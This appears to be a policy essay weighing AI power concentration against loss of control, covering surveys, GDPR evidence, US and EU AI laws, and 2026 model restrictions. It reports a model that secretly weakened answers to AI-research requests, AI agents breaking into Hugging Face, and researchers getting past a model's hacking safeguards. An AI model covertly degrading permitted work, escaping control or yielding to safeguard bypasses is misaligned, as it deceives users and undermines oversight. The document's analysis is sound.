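People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately by voting and shopping, but also simply by being needed as workers, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour. Consumer spending, funded largely by wages, makes up about 70% of output.

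Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so most companies replace their people with AI. Wages fall, and businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The government collects more of its taxes from AI profits and less from workers, so it has less to lose by ignoring workers. The companies that gain from automation spend some of their profits to influence politics and culture, which makes automation harder to limit.

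Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. The relative kind might go unnoticed because people can grow richer while it happens. If an economy's output grows from $100 to $1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, workers' income rises from $60 to $100, but they direct a much smaller part of the economy. If their share fell to 1%, they would receive $10 and might be unable to afford food or housing, especially if AI companies were bidding for the same land and energy. That would be absolute disempowerment. Welfare payments or shares in AI companies could make up the difference, though people would then depend on whoever decided whether to keep paying.

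Competition drives this process, so thirty companies might bring it about faster than three. It does not require a monopoly, a plot or an AI system that acts against its designers' intentions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend will not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Publishing model weights would not obviously help either, because free models can replace workers as easily as expensive models can.

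The argument's weak point is its assumption that people would fail to act while they still had influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that several accounts, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume that technology would progress without interruption while people gradually lost power. But workers who were losing their incomes could vote for higher taxes on AI, strike, or demand limits on automation, and any of these might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance. Whether the resistance succeeded would probably depend on how fast automation happened. American voters would have about ten presidential elections to respond if it took forty years, but only one if it took four.

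### What experts expect

Two surveys have asked experts to compare these dangers. Both used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and learn about one another's views between rounds.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert was given a list of 24 risks and rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and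 once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| | Power centralisation | AI misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | 80 | 125 |
| Average chance of catastrophe without new precautions | 18% | About 17% |
| Average chance with practical precautions | 11% | 9% |

The figure of about 17% is calculated from a reported eight-point fall to 9%. A one-point difference between two groups this small is not meaningful, because the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12% to 25%. The experts who rated power centralisation gave it an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to pick up to three top concerns, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Loss of control may have ranked lower because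 it was split across more than one category. "Dangerous capabilities", which 21.6% chose, includes harm from misaligned systems as well as from criminals.

The word "catastrophic" covers too wide a range of harms for these numbers to settle the argument. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A company that overcharged 100 million customers by $20 a month would cost them $120 billion in five years, so an expert could count high prices alone as a catastrophe. The definition of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert justified a rating of severe harm, one level below catastrophic, by predicting that incumbents would squeeze AI start-ups until their investors lost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That would be far less serious than a dictatorship.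 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong in the same class as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

The panel's probabilities are probably also too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one tournament's definition of catastrophe required 800 million deaths. However, the panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which might have raised its estimate for misalignment.

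One anonymous expert thought power centralisation would persist because "pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition". This is a good argument, but the average estimates give it little support. Precautions reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe by seven points for power centralisation and by eight for misalignment.

The other survey is smaller and European. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 policymakers, academics and other specialists in April 2024, and 22 answered the first round. Each could choose up to three risks as the most prominent for democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 (55%) chose the concentration of power in AI companies, more than chose any other risk, and five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. Because people could choose more than one risk, the 55% is not the share who thought concentration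 was the greatest danger.

The question also favoured concentration because it was about democracy, which a company can damage without killing anyone. The gap nearly disappeared when the same panel ranked seven emerging issues in AI governance, with 1 as the most important. Concentration averaged 3.52, and the misalignment and safety of advanced models averaged 3.76. Only two respondents came from industry, and the whole panel answered more than two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

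Ojanen and colleagues asked the panel how desirable it would be for safety concerns to severely restrict larger and more capable models, including open-source ones. The average answer was 3.33 out of 5, slightly more favourable than neutral. This is surprising because the panel often named corporate power as a danger, and critics expect this kind of restriction to increase it.

### Whether concentration is the greater risk

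Some people think concentration is the greater risk because it can happen even if alignment succeeds. The premise is true, as the company with perfectly obedient models shows, but the conclusion does not follow. Let *p* be the chance that people lose control of AI, and let *q* be the chance that a few people or companies end up dominating everyone else if control is kept. Concentration is then the more likely outcome only if

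(1 − p)q > p, or equivalently q > p / (1 − p)

For concentration to be more likely than loss of control, *q*, the chance of concentration if control is kept, has to be more than about 11% when the chance of losing control is 10%, and more than about 43% when it is 30%. If the chance of losing control is 50% or higher, concentration cannot be the more likely of the two. The fact that concentration can happen after alignment succeeds shows only that *q* is more than zero.

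A better version of the argument is that successful alignment makes *q* larger. Would-be dictators have good reason to fear an AI that might turn on them, and they lose that reason once developers can make AI reliably obedient. But this depends on whom the AI obeys. If developers trained models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, alignment would make *q* smaller. People who say alignment has succeeded should therefore specify whether the system serves its owner, its user or the public.

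The two chances also affect each other. A single dominant developer would have no competitor to race, which might reduce *p*, but competition to become dominant could first lead several developers to take greater risks. Somebody who used AI to seize a country would also have to trust it with weapons while removing many of the people who might have noticed it misbehaving. 80,000 Hours, which considers concentration a serious problem, is unsure whether concentration would make the other dangers of AI better or worse overall.

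The usual reply to the argument from alignment is that people can reverse a bad distribution of power but not extinction. They can clearly reverse high prices, and they can usually reverse political influence. Dictatorships have often ended too. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, before a Vietnamese invasion removed them from power. Spain became a democracy after Franco died.

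80,000 Hours argues that AI could close off these exits. Strikes do not work if nobody needs the strikers, and an uprising is hopeless against an army of machines. AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no neighbour to invade it. If all of this happened, reversal might be impossible. The surviving population might still be comfortable, because a completely secure ruler would have less reason to be brutal and plenty of wealth to share. But it might also suffer for longer than any population in history. Whether such a future would be better than extinction is a question of values that cannot be settled by surveying AI experts.

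Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call humanity permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic way to regain it. Neither a long period without recovery nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves this. Extinction meets this definition automatically. Anyone who predicts permanent rule by a few people has to explain why others would have no realistic way to regain influence, even if the rulers quarrelled. So far, the explanations rest on abilities that AI might acquire rather than on anything a company has done.

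The same test applies to loss of control. An escaped system might cause terrible damage and still leave people able to rebuild. The July break-in ended when a company cut off the agents' access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even the collapse of civilisation would not by itself cause extinction, because people live in many different places and circumstances. It is therefore unfair to treat every loss of control as extinction while treating every concentration of power as temporary.

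How often each danger becomes permanent matters most. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI, and a quarter of those cases are permanent disasters. The chance of permanent disaster from loss of control is then 2.5%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of concentration if people keep control, or 18% overall, and that a tenth of those cases become permanent. The chance of permanent disaster from concentration is then 1.8%, lower than from loss of control even though concentration is almost twice as likely. If a fifth of the concentration cases became permanent, the chance would be 3.6%, higher than from loss of control. Nobody knows these fractions well enough to say which danger is greater.

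A government deciding whether to adopt a safety rule needs to know how much the rule would change each danger. Suppose a rule reduced the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 8%, but raised the chance of concentration, if people keep control, from 20% to 25%. If a quarter of the cases of lost control and a tenth of the cases of concentration led to permanent disaster, the chance of disaster from loss of control would fall from 2.5% to 2.0%, and the chance from concentration would rise from 1.8% to 2.3%. The total would stay at 4.3%. A rule that gave the same protection with less concentration would be worth having, even to someone who feared a few companies more than a rogue AI.

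## Whether AI safety laws favour the largest companies

Nobody has yet measured whether an AI safety law makes the industry more concentrated. California's took effect only in January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. But economists have studied a privacy law that the European Union applied to large and small companies on the same day, and found that it helped the largest ones, at least for a while.

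### What Europe's privacy law did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how companies anywhere in the world collect, share and use personal data about people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted. One week after GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers on average. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and concentration rose by 17%. On the most common measure, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares, that is like going from 100 equal suppliers to about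 85.

Google and Facebook drove the increase in concentration, though GDPR did not mention them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large supplier because its product is better, or because it seems more likely to obey the law, which would reduce the site's own legal risk. Concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so it seems that the sites, not their visitors, chose the big suppliers.

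By the end of 2018 most of the effect had disappeared. The exception was advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its old level at the end of the year. But regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have stopped worrying and gone back to their old suppliers. Strict enforcement might have made the effect last longer.

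GDPR hurt phone apps more. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, the losses included promising apps as well as poor ones. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps beyond what they paid.

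GDPR may not have caused all of the fall. It covered apps from all over the world, so the researchers struggled to find unaffected apps to compare, and other changes in the Play Store around the same time could have contributed. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey supports the general finding but suggests a smaller effect, although it missed developers who had given up altogether.

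AI safety laws will probably burden small firms much less than GDPR did. GDPR applied to a student's free app as well as to Google. It also reduced revenue, because apps earned most of their money from advertising and GDPR made ads harder to target. The main American AI safety laws place no requirements on most developers and don't restrict how developers make money. Complying with GDPR could easily cost more than a small app earned, but complying with the AI laws costs very little compared with the billions of dollars spent on a frontier model.

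The websites' behaviour is a better reason to worry that AI safety laws will favour large companies. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a famous developer with a published safety plan and a start-up that is legally exempt from publishing one. The hospital's lawyers might insist on a published plan anyway. The exemption would save the start-up some paperwork, but it would not make cautious customers buy from it.

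### Who the AI laws cover

Four laws and bills set different thresholds for regulating AI models. All four measure a model by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) its developer used to train it. California's SB 1047 also counted the cost of training.

| | Developers it covers | Main duties | Official power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, testing, yearly outside audit | None in advance, but the attorney general could sue |
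| California's SB 53 (2025) | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and test summaries, report serious incidents | None in advance |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | None in advance |
| EU AI Act | All developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy, plus risk evaluation, security and incident reports for the largest models | The European Commission can order a model off the market |

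The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the strictest of the American measures, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of certain disasters costing at least $500 million. Developers would have judged this themselves, without asking for permission. If they broke the bill's rules and caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have fined them up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. A first violation could have cost a company up to $10 million if it had spent $100 million on computing, or up to $200 million if it had spent $2 billion.

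Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes his objection that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A bill that met his objection would have regulated more small developers.

SB 53, which California enacted a year later, imposes few requirements on small developers. A company with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue must publish a report of basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, most of which it could write in an afternoon. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Larger companies must publish a full account of how they manage catastrophic risks, update it every year, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models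 they use internally.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives some support to people who fear capture. Legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and then made the practice compulsory. Dickinson warned that lawmakers would turn incumbents' habits into rules. The damage here should be small, because a newcomer doesn't need a framework until it earns $500 million a year, and can then write its own. But legislators added that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation, so the exemption may not be permanent.

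Legislators also dropped a more expensive requirement, for outside audits. A draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would have required these from 2030, once there were enough AI auditors to do the work.

New York's original RAISE Act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models, according to Mondaq. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

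The new test helps start-ups. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training and earned $50 million would have counted as large under the old definition but not under the new one. The lower fines mainly help the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. The duties could still grow, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

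The EU covers many more developers because its strictest duties begin at a tenth of the American computing threshold and it has no revenue test to protect start-ups. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation, but not if their models are above the EU's threshold. The EU makes developers report to regulators, while California makes them publish the information on their websites (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Publication should be better for newcomers, who can read how the leading companies test their models and copy whatever is useful.

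### How a threshold treats a newcomer

A fixed computing threshold gets stricter as chips get cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost $14 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, reaching the American threshold would cost about $17 million after six years, and the most advanced models would probably use far more computing by then.

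SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. In the example, a model trained with the same computing power would no longer have been covered within two years. SB 53 relies on its revenue test instead. It also requires a state department to recommend better definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Dickinson describes how agencies stop updating their rules when the procedure becomes too slow and risky, and legislatures can be even slower.

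A spending test burdens fast-growing entrants much more than a revenue test does, because AI start-ups spend money long before they earn it. SB 1047 would have applied to a company that spent $150 million training its first frontier model and had no customers. Under SB 53, the same company would have only the lighter duties until its revenue was large.

Compliance still takes a larger share of revenue from a company that has just passed the test than from a much larger one. If it requires 50 employees who cost $400,000 each, a company would spend $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. An extra cost of 4% of revenue would hurt, but it probably wouldn't decide whether a company could survive at the frontier.

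SB 1047's rules for operators of large computing clusters posed a less obvious problem for newcomers. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to ask who they were and what they wanted it for, judge whether they planned to train such a model, and be able to shut off the machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the machines for rent, so a start-up might have had to describe its plans to a competitor, while a company with its own data centres would not have had to tell anyone.

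The bill could also have been harder on open-weight models than on closed ones. It held the original developer responsible for copies and for most modified versions. Responsibility moved to somebody else only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to retrain the model. The bill sensibly limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. But before publishing weights, a developer would have had to consider what other people's modified copies might do, whereas the developer of an equally capable closed model could prevent dangerous modifications.

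SB 53 treats releasing a model's weights like any other release. The developer must publish the same report, and nothing in the law forbids the release. So someone who worries mainly about concentration has much less reason to object to SB 53 than to SB 1047.

### Who lobbied for what

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, then much smaller than Google or Meta, objected to the first version but said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, was among its most vocal opponents.

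The companies did not initiate the later laws either. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the official sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Amodei writes that Anthropic did support SB 53, the RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 315.

Most of the election money has come from opponents of strict AI rules. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose such rules. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Meta's committees planned to spend another $65 million in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. On these early figures, opponents of strict rules had about eight times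 as much to spend.

This is weak evidence against the theory that incumbents seek regulation, because the theory gives them little reason to want a law like SB 1047 or SB 53, which would cost them money without driving out competitors. If Stigler was right, incumbents should want control over who may enter the market, which neither California's legislators nor New York's offered them.

Research on AI lobbying up to early 2025 also finds that companies mostly tried to weaken rules. Only three of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. In another interviewee's more worrying account, large companies persuade governments to require what the companies already do, so they spend nothing extra while competitors have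 to catch up. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

AIAL looked for signs of capture in the news, using 75 Reuters articles about AI policy and 25 articles that members of the group had shared with one another. It listed 27 methods of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and two researchers independently searched each article for them. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape, another argument for fewer rules, appeared in 15.

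The counts are rough. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The two readers of each article named no method in common for 35 of the 100 articles before they discussed their answers. AIAL also says it did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

Small companies also lobby, and they can use political connections to seek lighter rules. AIAL mentions Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, then a young French AI company. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues brought up his lobbying for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral.

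*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also finds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, though large ones have often exploited existing rules. It names lawyers, media companies and the health and education industries among the groups that might try to influence an AI regulator because AI threatens their business. If they succeeded, they could limit what every AI company sells, and the largest AI companies might lose the most.

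### The regulators that AI companies proposed

In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading companies asked for something much closer to what Stigler described. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the institutions they used as models. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, a private body that American brokers pay for and the government oversees. Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Anthropic later circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October.

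| Proposal | Who would examine models | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The federal government, from the first day |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body | Nobody at first, though reviews could become compulsory |
| Altman | A US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries | The forum, by limiting access to frontier models and markets |
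| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who would need no licence | A court, if the government showed an imminent catastrophic risk |

All three men said they wanted to regulate only the most powerful models, but that would still include a start-up's first frontier model. Amodei's plan is the clearest example. It would require a company with no revenue to pass the same tests as Google if its model exceeded a threshold in computing power. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

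Waiting for approval would cost a start-up more than the tests themselves. If a review took three months, a start-up spending $50 million a month on staff and computing would spend $150 million before it could sell anything. An incumbent would have to wait just as long to release its new model, but could keep selling the old one. Axios says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to deal with certification.

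Reviews would begin as voluntary under Hassabis's plan, which makes it look milder, but customers might insist on a reviewed model, much as websites preferred large suppliers after GDPR. A newcomer would then need a review even if the law didn't require one. If the largest companies paid most of the review body's budget, they could also expect considerable influence over its standards.

Altman's forum would enforce its standards partly by threatening to withhold frontier models. The threat only works on countries that depend on those models and can't easily get them elsewhere. Competition from many independent developers would therefore make the forum much weaker, and would weaken it more than the other two plans.

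Critics soon suspected the companies' motives. The American Conservative compares regulating only frontier companies with a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope wanted trade associations that would keep prices high, and limited the plan to firms with at least 50 employees. Exempting small firms doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless, though none of the three AI regulators would set prices.

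Townhall published a sharper argument by the columnist Erick Erickson, who says that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost all of it. He argues that audits hurt start-ups more than large companies because they cost both about the same. Legal liability, he argues, grows with the harm a product does, so most of it would fall on the companies with the most customers. He complains that Amodei's September essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability. Support for liability is a good test of a company's sincerity, and Amodei later did somewhat better on it by writing that companies should face lawsuits even when they obey a safety law.

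Amodei gives another reason for changing position. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a strict law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported only disclosure requirements. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, showed that the risks had arrived.

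His plan would let the government reverse a release as well as block one, which a company seeking protection would not choose. Models already on sale would not get the special exemption that Yandle listed as a warning sign. The companies also had reason to ask for a law because the government had begun restricting their models without one. They might reasonably prefer a regulator with written limits to officials who improvise. This would explain why competitors with different views of the danger all changed their minds within a few months, but so would a shared wish to keep others out.

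Anthropic's leaked bill was weaker than what Amodei's essay proposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates also thought it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model, so officials would have much less power to keep a newcomer out, but they would also find it harder to stop a dangerous model from a large company. That looks more like the weak regulation feared by most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study than like a barrier to entry.

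The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it would relieve companies with more than $500 million in revenue of the most work, because the state laws require little of anyone else.

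## Restrictions on access and pace imposed without new laws

In 2026, officials and AI companies restricted access to frontier AI at least five times without a new law. In most cases they feared that people would use it for hacking.

| What they restricted | Who decided | Who lost access | For how long | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic | Everyone outside a group of selected organisations | About two months, until Anthropic released a similar model with more safeguards | The selected organisations |
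| Claude Fable 5's help with AI research (June) | Anthropic | Customers who seemed to be building frontier AI | A few days in secret, then openly | Possibly Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | The US Commerce Department | All customers | 19 days for Fable 5, and longer for Mythos 5 outside approved US organisations | Competing developers, including Chinese ones |
| GPT-5.6 (26 June) | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Everyone except about 20 companies | About two weeks | Those companies |
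| Weaknesses in cryptography (public in December) | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the government | Outside researchers | No end date | The companies and the National Security Agency (NSA) |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not release it to the public. The company wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It offered the model to nearly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In early June it invited about 150 more organisations.

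Early access to a model can give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Suppose an attacker with the model needs a week to turn a flaw into an attack, and a software company needs a month to check the flaw and distribute a fix. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has about three weeks to do damage. If the company gets it two months earlier, it can distribute the fix before the attacker has the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, now that models can find so many.

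The public could not use the model but still benefited when software makers used it to fix their programs. The partners, however, also learned to work with a frontier model before their competitors did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic had a good reason to start with companies like these, since so many people use their software, but choosing partners this way favours the companies everyone already depends on. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were also launch partners, so smaller security firms that Anthropic had not chosen had to compete with them without the model.

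Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public in June. It kept the versions with fewer safeguards for organisations it had vetted, and the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that this arrangement still applied to Mythos 5.1. The initial delay had become a lasting division between the customers Anthropic trusts with its strongest hacking tools and everyone else.

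### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Researchers began complaining about Fable 5 within hours of its release. They had found a paragraph in its system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, on how the model handled requests related to cutting-edge AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the model would quietly give a weaker answer when it detected such a request, such as one for help building the infrastructure to train large models.

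The secrecy made this worse than a refusal, because a researcher who is refused can use another model, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may abandon a good idea or spend days looking for a mistake in the wrong place. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile". Anthropic apologised within days for making "the wrong tradeoff".

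Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Fable 5 would now openly refuse the requests it flagged or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company trying to build a competitor to Claude would know it was being restricted, but it still could not use Anthropic's best public model for the work.

If the purpose was to slow AI that builds better AI, limiting customers was an odd way to do it, because it did not slow Anthropic's own use of the model. According to Fortune, Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. This rule would do more to spread power among developers than to slow them down. Howard was wrong that it would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", because a company in second place could use the best model to build a better one, and the company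 it overtook could then do the same.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". That included some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

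The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on sale could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. The government never published the order or its evidence, so outsiders had no good way to judge.

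Some people suspected that officials had another motive. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order continued this feud. But a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to ...".

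The government restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, which is some evidence that officials were worried about the technology and not only angry with one company. But they treated OpenAI more gently, so the feud may still have affected how they handled Anthropic.

The order kept Anthropic's model off the market for 19 days. If a model leads its competitors for three months, that is about a fifth of its lead. To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Commerce Department negotiated these terms in private, so the next developer cannot use them as a guide.

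Foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off with a letter. At a G7 lunch that June with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned about the United States being able to "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. He thought this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In the middle of the same month, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, a model that American officials could not switch off.

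### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Officials stepped in before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. No American AI company had received such a request before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

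Fortune notes that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. That is technically true, but the government had just removed a competitor's best models from the market. Altman had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news".

Two weeks of early access may not give the 20 companies much of an advantage, but routine early access would give them more. If the government limited each new model to approved partners for 30 days, and a better model arrived every three months, those partners would have the best available AI to themselves for a third of the time. An approved bank could find weaknesses in its systems, or opportunities in the market, a month before an unapproved bank could.

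De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government had not published how it selected the approved organisations. A company that wants early access therefore has a reason to build relationships with officials, which is easier for a company that already has an office in Washington.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorise a licensing system. Just Security observed that a mandatory system would have needed a statute and that the order cited none. It predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run a mandatory system without one.

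Officials did not call the arrangement mandatory, but ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers against Anthropic, and two weeks after that OpenAI did what the White House asked. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full case as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the president now in effect decides what standards frontier models must meet, who can use them early and when companies may release them.

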